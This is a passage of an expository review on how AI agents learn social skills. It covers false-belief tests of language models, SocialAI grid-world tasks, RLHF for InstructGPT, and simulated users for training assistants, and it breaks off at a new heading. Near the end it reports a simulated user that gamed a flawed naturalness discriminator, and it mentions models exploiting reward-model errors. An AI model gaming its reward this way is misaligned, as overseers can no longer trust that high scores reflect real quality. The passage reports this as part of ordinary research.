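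The best-known defence of learning from text began as a reply to a different objection, that words in a language model refer to nothing. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. It might talk sensibly about coconuts but couldn't pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answered that meaning depends mostly on how concepts relate to one another. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online and still be a stamp, if someone paid for it so that a letter would be delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned much of what "stamp" means.

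They also explain how text could contain this knowledge. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. In some physical systems with many dimensions, measuring a single quantity over time is enough to reconstruct how the whole system behaves. The same reasoning could apply to social knowledge, since what people believe and want also shapes what they write.

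This part extends their argument, which is mainly about what words mean. Piantadosi and Hill themselves list "knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words" among the things that language models still lacked, citing Bisk and colleagues. They add that experience of acting in a world like ours may lead to the most human-like understanding. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a model may learn by taking part, but Piantadosi and Hill think that it can understand a good deal before it does. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language researchers were also split in a 2022 survey, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

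False-belief stories provide a partial test. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) used them to examine the idea that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from hearing language. If they do, a model trained on text should learn some of this reasoning too. The paper tested one model, GPT-3, and concluded that language could explain part of the human ability but not all of it.

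*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 41 models whose weights are public. In each of 192 short passages, someone moves an object, and its owner either sees this or doesn't. The model then completes a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". Fourteen models responded reliably to what the owner had seen. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with about 82.7% for people. The models averaged 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better.

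These results fit the claim that text is not enough, but they don't establish it. Trott and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, and they say the gap could come from a lack of physical grounding, a lack of social interaction, or something innate in people. Later training also makes a large difference. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used a harder test, in which a model must identify what one character believes about another character's false belief. A model trained only to predict text scored 9%. The version also trained to follow instructions scored 94%, and the leading models made no errors.

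Learning to follow instructions is closer to conversation than predicting text is, but it can rely on written examples and doesn't require a partner who responds. The same study found that models without this extra training could reach top scores if the prompt set out the steps. They had apparently learned much of the ability from text alone, and the later training led models to use it unprompted.

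A correct answer does not show how a model reached it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even one who had seen the object move. The models seem to be using a shortcut, although Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people.

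Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*) looked inside a model as it solved such stories. The model used much the same parts of its network for an outdated belief, an outdated photograph, and a copied list in computer code that no longer matched the original. When they transferred its internal signal for outdated photographs into its processing of stories about beliefs, its answers changed at least as much as when they transferred the signal for outdated beliefs. The model therefore seems to rely largely on a general ability to detect that a record no longer matches the world. The reasoning in *The SocialAI school* implies that this is not an objection, because a machine need not solve the problem as people do.

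All these tests measure literal theory of mind. They are strong evidence that a model can learn to report false beliefs without a partner, so the claim that interaction is necessary fails for that ability. They don't show whether interaction is necessary for social competence, because the model never has to decide whether to tell Sally about the marble, and Sally never replies. Trott and colleagues suggest building each proposed cause of the gap into the training of language models. For social interaction, that could mean training two copies of a model on the same text, letting only one practise with partners who respond, and then testing both with new partners.

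## What reinforcement-learning agents failed to learn from scripted social partners

In July 2021, Kovač and colleagues presented SocialAI 1.0, a set of six tasks built to test how existing methods cope with richer social settings. In these tasks, an agent shares a room with characters who teach it, threaten it or lie to it. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the tasks passed none of the tests. Results on easier versions of some tasks suggest that only part of the difficulty was social.

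### Six tasks with other characters

Each task takes place in a room of 8 by 8 squares. The agent sees the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, as in BabyAI. Four numbers describe each square, giving the type of thing on it, its colour, its state and, if it is a character, the direction it faces. The agent also receives a record of what the characters have told it in that episode, labelled with the speaker's name, such as "John: go to the red door". All the characters are scripted partners.

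At each step, the agent can move, speak, or do both. To speak, it chooses a template and a word to put in it. The task with the most talking has four templates and 16 words, which make 64 possible sentences. Most of these, such as "Open the window", are useless. Under the BabyAI reward formula, an agent that succeeds after t steps receives 1 − 0.9 · t / t_max, and one that fails receives nothing.

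The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that John Schulman and others introduced in 2017. PPO alternates between acting and updating. The agent first plays for a while with its current policy. As in the training of Hermann and colleagues' agent, actions that turned out better than the network had estimated then become more likely, but PPO changes their probabilities only a little at a time. If A is the difference between the result and the estimate, and ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises

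E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, the objective stops increasing once a successful action is 1.2 times as likely as before, so a single lucky episode can't change the policy much. The agent then discards the old episodes and plays again with the new policy, so PPO learns only from actions the agent still takes under the current policy.

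Kovač and colleagues adapted BabyAI's network design and added outputs for speech. They trained three versions of the agent. One used plain PPO, another also earned an exploration bonus for seeing or hearing new things, and the third was a control that received no information about the characters. They trained each version 16 times on each task, for 30 million steps per run, but did not train the control on the mixture of all six tasks. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that each version solved.

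| Task | What the agent has to do | PPO | PPO with bonus | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | Find the right door by asking characters, one of whom lies | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Dance | Repeat a three-step dance, including any words | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CoinThief | Hand over as many coins as a thief can see | 45 | 47 | 38 |
| DiverseExit | Ask for directions in the way that each of 12 characters prefers | 25 | 25 | 24 |
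| ShowMe | Watch which switch a character presses, then press it too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | Play the partner's role after training only in its own | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| All six mixed | Recognise the task, then solve it | 6 | 8 | not tested |

In DiverseExit, ShowMe and Help, the agents' scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of a control agent that could not see the characters, and in TalkItOut plain PPO scored the same as the control. The scores are easier to interpret with this control, since 45% in CoinThief is only seven points above the 38% that an agent can reach without seeing the thief.

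### A wizard, a liar and four doors

In TalkItOut, the agent has to leave a room with four doors. One is the exit, which opens if the agent stands in front of it and says "Open sesame". Saying this at any other door ends the episode without a reward. The room also contains a wizard and two guides, Jack and John. One guide is honest, and the other always names a wrong door. Which guide is honest changes from episode to episode, so the agent can't simply memorise whom to trust. The colours and positions of the doors also change.

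Kovač and colleagues give an example of a successful episode. The agent walks up to the wizard, says "How are you?" and asks where the exit is. The wizard tells it to ask John. The agent asks Jack first, who sends it to the red door, and then John, who sends it to the blue one. It goes to the blue door and says the passphrase.

An agent could do fairly well without the wizard. If it believed the first guide it met, it would be right half the time. It could do better by asking the same guide twice, because an honest guide repeats his answer, while the liar picks a wrong door afresh each time. If the liar picks at random among the three wrong doors, he contradicts himself two times in three, and the agent can then go to the other guide. This gives a success rate of 1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 5/6, or 83%.

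The table compares the average rewards for these strategies. The task allows 100 steps, and the step counts in the table are assumptions for illustration.

| Strategy | Steps | Chance of success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everyone and try a door | 10 | 1/4 | 0.23 |
| Ask a guide but make no use of the answer | 25 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| Ask a guide and believe the answer | 25 | 1/2 | 0.39 |
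| Ask a guide twice, and change guides if the answers differ | 31 on average | 5/6 | 0.60 |
| Ask the wizard, then the guide he names | 40 | 1 | 0.64 |

Asking the wizard can bring nearly three times the reward of ignoring everyone, yet the agent learned to ignore everyone. When it first happens to ask for directions, it hasn't learned to connect the word "blue" in the answer with the blue door. It still picks the right door a quarter of the time, but takes longer, so its average reward falls (second row of the table) and PPO makes asking less likely. Once the agent stops asking, it gets no answers and can't learn to use them.

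The agent is also unlikely to ask by accident. It has to stand near a character, and a random sentence has a 1 in 64 chance of being the right greeting and the same chance of being the right question. "Open sesame" is just as unlikely at first, but saying it at a door brings a reward a quarter of the time, so the agents did learn to say it.

Kovač and colleagues had already tested these explanations in SocialAI 0.1, the April 2021 version. There the agent had only 40 steps but did not have to greet anyone. They tried the task with and without the liar, and they also gave one agent an exploration bonus for language:

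r = C / (N + 1)ᴹ

N is the number of times the agent has already heard the same remark in that episode, and C and M are constants. Because the characters speak only when spoken to, this effectively rewards the agent for getting one of them to say something new. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test episodes that each agent solved, as Kovač and colleagues reported it.

| Agent | With the liar | Without the liar |
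|---|---|---|
| PPO with exploration bonus | 23.6 | 99.6 |
| PPO | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| PPO, unable to hear | 26.0 | 24.6 |
| Random actions | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Plain PPO ignored the guides even when nobody lied, so deception did not cause its failure. The same network solved that version almost perfectly once it had a reason to start conversations. The agent could therefore understand answers in this simpler task, and had failed because it did not explore enough.

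The bonus did not help when the liar was present. Kovač and colleagues saw this as a failure to deal with several characters and to recognise bad intentions. But an agent that simply believed the first guide would have scored about 50%, and this one scored 23.6%, so it seems to have used neither guide's directions. In the July version, the agent with the bonus scored only 12%. One possible reason is that the liar kept changing his answer, so the bonus may have rewarded the agent for continuing to question him and hear new remarks.

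Removing the liar also shortens the task, because the agent no longer needs the wizard. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from dishonesty and how much from needing more steps to reach the reward. Another version could have kept the extra steps without any lies by having an honest guide who would speak only after the wizard had introduced the agent.

### Learning to start a conversation

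The agents seem to have failed two of the other tasks at the same early stage as TalkItOut. In ShowMe, a character waits for the agent to make eye contact, presses one of three switches to unlock the door, and leaves. The door then locks again, and the agent has to press the same switch and follow. An agent that made eye contact, waited, and then guessed a switch would succeed about a third of the time. The agents scored 0%, so they evidently didn't get as far as guessing, and their score is weak evidence about whether they could learn from a demonstration.

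In DiverseExit, the 12 characters differ in how they like a stranger to approach. Some want eye contact, some want the agent to stand close, and some want to be poked. If the agent's first attempt is wrong, the character gives no directions for the rest of the episode. An agent that uses the same approach on every character gets directions in one episode out of 12 and guesses among the four doors in the rest, so it succeeds 1/12 + 11/12 · 1/4 = 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing alone. With 50 steps allowed, finding the exit earns a reward of 0.82 after 10 steps and 0.64 after 20. The gain would therefore disappear if the approach lengthened a 10-step episode to 20, since 0.25 × 0.82 and 0.31 × 0.64 are both about 0.2. The agent has almost no incentive to learn its first social routine, even though knowing all 12 would let it find the exit every time.

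*The SocialAI school* tested a more gradual way of learning such routines. In its rooms, the agent can't reach an apple until it uses the right one of two objects, for example by opening a box or pulling a lever. A partner knows which object is right. If the agent uses the wrong one, both objects stop working for that episode. In the hardest version, the agent has to say "Help, please" while making eye contact. The partner then calls out "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" as the agent moves around.

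Agents trained with plain PPO on this version alone failed to learn it. Others first trained on a mixture of easier and harder episodes. In some, the partner gave hints without any introduction, while in others it required only eye contact or only the words. Once these agents reached a set success rate, they trained on the hardest version alone. *The SocialAI school* reports that they solved the task, and that they learned faster if the mixture also included episodes in which the partner fetched the apple and left it for them.

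This resembles the scaffolding that Bruner described, although the experimenters chose the stages in advance and the partner did not adjust its help to each learner. The easy episodes removed the obstacle that stopped agents from learning TalkItOut. An agent that gets hints without asking can learn what "Hot" means and earn rewards for it, so hints are already somewhat useful to the agent when it later has to make eye contact to get them.

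In the longer, 2023 version of *The SocialAI school*, an agent with an exploration bonus learned the full introduction without the graded help of easier episodes, and reached 97.9%. The experimenters could therefore get agents to start a conversation by changing either the room or the learner. In pilot tests, a bonus that simply counted what the agent had seen or heard in the current episode worked better than RND and RIDE, two leading methods from ordinary reinforcement learning.

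Agents that had learned to get information still had trouble judging which remarks to believe. When the partner named the colour of the right object after making eye contact, agents reached 95.9% on the objects they trained with. In another version, the partner also named a random colour before making eye contact, and only what it said afterwards was reliable. Agents did not master this version, which required them to treat remarks differently depending on whether the partner was addressing them. Making that distinction is part of joint attention. *The SocialAI school* suggests that the early remark was especially confusing because it was right half the time by chance.

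These agents had no trouble learning from a partner whose remarks were always true, and neither did the agents in TalkItOut without the liar. Both failed when some of the remarks were unreliable. The random colour involves no bad intentions, so an inability to recognise liars can't explain both failures. The agents may have had a more general difficulty with evidence whose value depends on when it arrives or where it comes from.

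### What the thief can see

CoinThief comes closest to a test of false belief. A thief next to the agent demands all its coins. Six coins lie around the room, but the thief sees only a 5 by 5 area, smaller than the agent's view, and also looks once to the left or right. The agent has to name exactly the number of coins the thief has seen. If it names fewer, the thief knows it is holding some back, and if it names more, it gives away coins it could have kept.

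To check what made this hard, Kovač and colleagues marked the coins visible to the thief in the agent's view. The success rate rose from 45% to 81% for plain PPO and from 47% to 75% for PPO with the bonus. The agents could therefore count coins and name the number fairly well. Most of their trouble in the original task came from working out which coins the thief had seen.

It is less clear that this is a failure of social understanding. To solve the task, the agent has to remember the two directions the thief looked, work out which squares the thief could see each time, and count the coins on them. The problem would be the same if the thief were a lamp and the agent had to count the coins in its invisible beam. An agent might find this geometry hard without having any special difficulty with other minds. Kovač and colleagues did not test a lamp version, so the 36-point difference could come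 from the geometry, from taking another's perspective, or both.

A related experiment in *The SocialAI school* had a more encouraging result. Its design came from a study in which apes took only the food that a dominant male couldn't see. The agent earned a reward for eating an apple only if its rival wasn't looking at the apple. Agents succeeded more often than a version that couldn't see the rival, so they had learned something about where the rival was looking. They did worse than an agent alone in the room, but that is a demanding comparison because an agent with no rival never has to wait. Unlike in TalkItOut, the agent could use the social information without having to ask anything first.

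### Changing places

In the Help task, lava divides the room in two. One participant, the Exiter, is on the side with two locked doors. The Helper is on the other side, where two switches each unlock one door. Pressing both switches ends the episode in failure, so the participants have to agree on a door. They do this by going to the door or its switch and making eye contact.

Kovač and colleagues trained agents only as the Exiter, and the agents became almost perfect in less than two million steps. When the researchers put the same agents in the Helper's role without further training, success fell to 15% or less. Even that rate overstates how well the agents could play the Helper. They kept behaving like Exiters and sometimes pressed the right switch by accident, because PPO picks its actions partly at random.

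Kovač and colleagues called this result unsurprising. Training adjusts a policy only in the situations the agent encounters. As an Exiter, the agent never stood beside a switch while somebody waited at a door, so no reward had affected what it would do there. The Exiter also had little need to pay attention to how the Helper did its job, because the scripted Helper went to the switch for whichever door was closer to the agent and waited for eye contact.

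*The SocialAI school* used a fairer test, modelled on an experiment with children and apes. In that experiment, participants learned one role in a joint activity and then the other. Children learned the second role faster if they had practised the first, but apes did not. In the version for agents, called MarblePass, one participant pushes a marble across the room and the other redirects it into a machine that produces apples for both.

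Some agents trained on redirecting the marble, and all of them then had to learn to push it. If the agents trained on redirecting had learned faster than beginners, it could have been just because they knew how marbles move. The control agents therefore practised alone, with a marble already on their side of the room, and learned about marbles and machines but not about working with a partner. This is the cleanest comparison in any of these studies, because both groups had similar physical practice and differed in whether a partner took part.

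According to *The SocialAI school*, the agents that had trained with a partner learned the new role slightly more slowly than the control agents. Their training had not taught them what the partner was doing. They had probably learned just to wait for the partner to move, which was a bad habit in the new role because they had to push the marble first.

The researchers then tested whether more varied practice would help. Both groups also trained in both roles of six other joint activities, which brought the total to 13 environments. The agents that had trained with a partner no longer did worse than the other group, but they did no better either. The added variety had apparently made the agents rely less on the habits of one role without teaching them anything useful about the other.

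Several of the thirteen environments are nearly identical. In four of the six added activities, one participant opens one of two coloured boxes and the other has to use the object of the same colour, so only the type of object changes. The experiment therefore shows that this mixture wasn't enough, but not whether hundreds of activities with different structures would be. The comparison with children is also uneven, because the children had been taking turns with other people all their lives, while the networks had no experience outside these environments.

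This result is consistent with the success of graded help. In the experiment with introductions, the agents learned parts of the routine from easier episodes before the researchers tested them on it, and the final test used the same six kinds of object. In MarblePass, the agents had to use what they knew about one role to play another that they had never played in that activity. Graded variety helped agents learn a hard task, but the researchers did not test whether it would help them with a new task.

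### Familiar signals with unfamiliar objects

*The SocialAI school* tested whether agents could transfer what they had learned about pointing to a new object. An agent made eye contact with a partner, who then pointed to one of two objects. Agents trained on five such problems, involving boxes, switches, levers, marbles and machines, and also practised opening a single door with nobody else in the room. The test combined these skills by having a partner point to one of two doors.

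Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time in the training problems but only 45.2% of the time with doors, where guessing would give 50%. Since that is close to chance, the agents evidently could still use a door but did not follow the partner's pointing when choosing one.

The pattern was the same when the partner used words. After training in which the partner named the colour of the right object, agents failed to choose the right door in the test. Agents that trained with "Hot" and "Cold" failed too. Their average success rate in training was only 71.4%, but two of the eight runs had collapsed to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%. *The SocialAI school* points out that "red" can mean "open the red box" in one room and "push the marble towards the red generator" in another.

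Here too, the problem may not have been specifically social. The agents had seen pointing and doors, but never together. Neural networks can sometimes combine familiar things in new ways, as Hermann and colleagues' agent did with colours and shapes, but five kinds of object may be too few for an agent to learn that pointing works for any object. An arrow painted on the floor would have been a useful control. The failure would be social if agents followed the arrow to a new door but ignored a partner's finger, while ignoring both would show a general weakness in applying a signal to a new object.

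Another experiment shows how training can make a partner unnecessary. The partner demonstrated how to use an object, for example by opening a box or pushing a machine, and then put everything back as it was. The agent had to use the object the same way, and a wrong action blocked access to the apple. Afterwards, the researchers gave the agent a door, which it had never encountered. Infants get steadily better at this kind of imitation between 9 and 15 months.

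With a large exploration bonus, agents focused so much on the partner that they completed the introduction but not the task. With a small one, they ignored the partner and still solved the training problems perfectly, because they could learn how each object worked on their own. Neither kind of agent could use the demonstration when it encountered the door.

Ignoring the partner was a sensible policy during training because each object worked the same way in every episode. Boxes always opened and machines always needed a push, so an agent that remembered this had nothing to gain by watching. If each object had worked differently from one episode to the next, the agent could have found out what to do only by watching the demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that agents don't learn to imitate when they don't need to, but it doesn't test whether they could learn to imitate if they had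 to.

### Whether the network was the problem

Kovač and colleagues took the 2021 results as support for their view that social agents need a different architecture. Their experiments in April had given some evidence that small changes weren't enough. They tried a network that read the conversation in both directions, one that could focus on particular parts of it, and one that represented the room differently. All three solved TalkItOut only when the liar was absent. Removing one of the network's memory layers made it fail even without the liar.

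These experiments compared networks of similar design, all of which began with no knowledge of language or people. None was much larger than the others or had experience of other tasks, so the experiments can't show whether an agent needs a special mechanism for understanding minds, a bigger memory, or more prior knowledge. The same networks succeeded on some social tasks after the researchers changed the reward or the order of training, so architecture can't have been the only obstacle.

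In 2021, Ndousse and others trained a reinforcement learning agent among other agents, and it learned to adapt to a new environment by following an expert. Bhoopchand and others reported similar experiments on a larger scale in 2022. According to *The SocialAI school*, Ndousse's agent needed certain constraints in its environment and an auxiliary task during training, much as Hermann and colleagues' agent had needed extra predictions to learn words. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore produce agents that learn from others during an episode. But these agents followed experts and did not have to decide whether to believe what someone told them, which was the harder part of TalkItOut.

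More recent research on social ability has largely turned to language models, whose training text already covers greetings, favours and lies. *The SocialAI school* tried GPT-4 in simplified text versions of its rooms. *SocialRL* (2026) trains language models by reinforcement learning and tests them on SOTOPIA and AgentSense, two collections of conversational social situations. A judge scores whether the agent reached its goal and how its relationship with the other character changed. These scores can't be compared with the 25% in TalkItOut, so they don't show whether a newer agent would succeed there despite the liar.

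## Language models trained by reinforcement learning with simulated partners

From 2022, reinforcement learning and language research largely merged, because a pretrained language model can serve as the policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The agents in TalkItOut had to discover by chance that questions get answers, but a language model's pretraining text already contains millions of questions with their answers. The model still needed a partner to train with. At first researchers had people judge single replies, and later they had a second language model play the human side of whole conversations.

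### Rewards for single replies

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. People wrote good replies to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked different replies to the same prompt. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which reply a person would prefer.
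3. The model answered a further set of about 31,000 prompts, and PPO made the kinds of reply that the reward model scored highly more likely.

OpenAI hired 40 people to do the writing and ranking. They preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the trained model was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its replies in 85% of comparisons.

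Researchers first developed this method for Atari games and simple simulated robots. It works much better on a model that can already write. Unlike the untrained agents in DeepMind's Playroom, GPT-3 succeeded often enough from the start for human judgments to be informative. The reward model also scores each attempt immediately, as the Atari score counter does, so people don't have to read every attempt.

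The reward now depended on what a person wanted, not only on the literal instruction. Ouyang and colleagues hoped the model would also meet unstated wishes, such as not being misled. But many prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the people ranking the responses often had to guess what someone else had wanted.

The exchange was as short as in the red door task. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a bandit environment, a problem with a single decision. The model receives one prompt, gives one reply and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. If a customer asks for a letter to a landlord, the model can ask what the letter is about, but it will never get an answer, just as the Playroom's agents got no answers from a recording.

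The third step also penalised the model for drifting too far from the version that had imitated people. This limits how much the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model. It also helps keep the language recognisable, which Prabhumoye and colleagues had tried to do by freezing the agent's partner.

### The user as the environment

To reward whole conversations, researchers need somebody to continue them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, set out what this means formally. Let o be the conversation so far, a the assistant's reply, and z what the user wants, which the assistant can't see. The next state is the same conversation with a and the user's next message added, so

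P(o′ | o, a) = U(next message | z, o, a)

where U gives the probability of each message the user might send. In the text adventure LIGHT, the partner's response was one of several things that determined what happened next. In a plain conversation it is the only one, so the user is the environment's transition function. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, make the same point in a survey of models that predict how a text environment will change. They treat a user's reply like a web page that loads after a click, except that there is rarely one correct reply.

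A predictable user exposes an assistant to few of the ways a conversation can go. In a conversation with five user messages, if the user can react to each reply in three ways, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible courses after the opening message, but only one if the user always reacts the same way. An assistant trained with that predictable user may do well on the one course and have no experience of the other 80.

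The simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play a person who wants something. According to Suh and colleagues, such models tend to be cooperative and well organised, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

### An experiment that changed only the user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with four different users. All four users ran on the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

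- a role-playing model that invents every message
- a role-playing model that begins with a real person's opening message
- a role-playing model with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers
- a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on the human side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots

Conversations ran for up to five exchanges. Two other language models then gave each conversation a score from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward was the average. These judges could see what the user wanted.

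The assistants learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no network to estimate returns. It runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is one conversation's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four conversations have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, μ and σ are both 0.5. Everything the assistant wrote in the two successful conversations gets an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely, while everything it wrote in the other two gets −1 and becomes less likely.

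The researchers recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked one, and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison in the human study | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-playing user, against the starting assistant | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
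| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the starting assistant | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Practice with the role-playing user made no measurable difference to people, although the assistant's reward rose a great deal during training. Because both trained assistants had the same algorithm, judges and starting model, the gap between them must come from the simulated user. This is close to the experiment proposed earlier for testing whether interaction matters, in which only one of two identical models practises with a partner. Here both models practised, but practice helped only the one trained with the other simulated user.

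Suh and colleagues tested all four trained assistants without live participants. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data, the assistant writes the next reply and three other models judge it against a list of requirements. The researchers also paired each assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training, including a second fine-tuned user trained on more recent conversations. The table shows the judges' scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

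| User in training | Win rate over the starting assistant on WildBench (%) | Score with its own training user | Score with the second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | – | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 55.4 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9 | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing, persona | 61.3 | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

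The assistant with the highest score in training was the weakest of the four with an unfamiliar user. Its training score was high partly because its partner was easy: even the starting assistant scored 68.5 with the simplest role-playing user. But its gain from training also shrank, from 20 points with its own user to 12 with the second fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned user lost none of its gain when it switched to the second. That result alone would be weak evidence, because the two fine-tuned users come from similar data, but the same assistant also scored highest with all three role-playing users.

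Using a larger role-playing model as the simulated user did not measurably improve the trained assistant. On WildBench, the assistant beat its starting version 63.3% of the time when trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-playing model from a newer family, and 61.3% of the time when trained with the original one, a difference within the margin of error. When Suh and colleagues enlarged the simulated user fine-tuned on human messages from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 68.4% to 75.0%. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely.

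The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing, where assistants trained with the fine-tuned user did 10 to 13 points better than those trained with the simplest role-playing one. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who asks. This fits the narrower claim that training with a social partner teaches social skills. The evidence covers only two small assistants, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the live test covered only writing.

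### Realistic users and varied users

On WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real opening messages 51.0% of the time (±2.8 points), which is indistinguishable from chance. Personas added about two points with the second fine-tuned user, but fine-tuning added another six.

This suggests that realism and diversity should be distinguished. A simulated user is realistic if a real person could plausibly behave that way. A set of simulated users is diverse if they differ from one another as much as real people do. A perfect imitation of one person would be realistic but would not provide diversity. A model that plays both an impatient customer and a chatty one provides some variety, but both customers may still explain everything at once and accept every correction.

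Fine-tuning the simulated user on WildChat probably made it both more realistic and more diverse, because the messages are real and come from many people. Suh and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effects of realism and diversity. Researchers could separate them by fine-tuning one simulated user on messages from similar people and another on the same number of messages from very different people. Diversity seems to matter in its own right. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports that simulators struggle to reproduce the range of real users, and that assistants trained with them generalise poorly to underrepresented users.

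A common way of measuring realism hides the difference. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop requests. They compared these people with 31 simulated users. For each habit, such as being polite, they took the human figure H and the simulator's figure M and computed

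2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

If real customers are polite in 20% of their messages and simulated customers in 60%, the score is 2 × 20 / 80 × 100 = 50. But a simulator whose customers were each polite in exactly 20% of their messages would score 100, even if some real customers are always polite and others never are.

Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other on an index that combines such scores with measures of task success and ratings, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers gave too much information at once, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake when a person would have objected.

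One result seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' findings. They produced their most useful simulated user by fine-tuning a model on the human side of WildChat, but UserLM-8B, which was trained the same way, scored only 62.0, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.1 playing a role. UserLM-8B is small, and people chatting with a bot about a story behave differently from customers who need a particular flight changed. Human data may therefore help mainly in the kind of conversation it comes from. A simulated user's resemblance to people may also be a poor guide to how much an agent learns from it, and Suh and colleagues argue for measuring the learning directly.

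### Training with less obliging customers

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured how far an easy partner can distort a test by keeping one agent, GPT-5.5, and changing only the customer in τ-bench. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real people, but 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. Small models not specially trained to play users lowered its success by about 15 points. Models built to simulate users came within about 10 points of the human figure.

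Phan and colleagues then built their own simulated user, MIMESIS, whose larger version has 9 billion parameters. They first trained it to continue conversations from the human side. They then trained it to write a private thought before each message, using ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also listed 13 things real users do, such as judging a reply by standards they haven't mentioned, gradually changing what they ask for, and not properly answering a clarifying question. They trained MIMESIS to do these things by reinforcement learning in customer-support conversations, rewarding it for showing the behaviour at a suitable moment, sounding natural and sticking to the facts of the case.

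On a test of how closely simulated users follow real conversations, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Several models already kept to a persona almost perfectly. MIMESIS was ahead mainly in how it passed on information over several turns, scoring 91.3 to Claude Opus 5's 69.5. That may explain why personas did so little for Suh and colleagues' assistant, since a good description of a customer doesn't make a model withhold a booking number until somebody asks for it.

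The team froze MIMESIS and used GRPO to train an agent with it as the simulated user. They trained a second agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5.

A further method raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a short note on how to improve each of the agent's replies. A copy of the agent that was given the note then estimated how likely each word of the original reply was. If the note made a word more likely, training reinforced that word more strongly. The agent had no notes during conversations, so it had to learn to apply the advice without them. In effect, the agent got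 feedback from its partner on what it had misunderstood, which no scripted partner in a grid world provided.

All nine test users are language models, so the result shows transfer between simulators but not to people. It also doesn't separate the effects of realism, variety and difficulty, because MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in all three.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained a simulated user to seem natural with a network that, much like the discriminator in DeepMind's Playroom, judged whether the user's messages looked human. The simulator learned to satisfy this flawed measure, which made its conversations less natural and easier to recognise as simulated. The network didn't receive the assistant's messages, so it couldn't judge whether the user was responding sensibly to them.

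### Users whose words get lost

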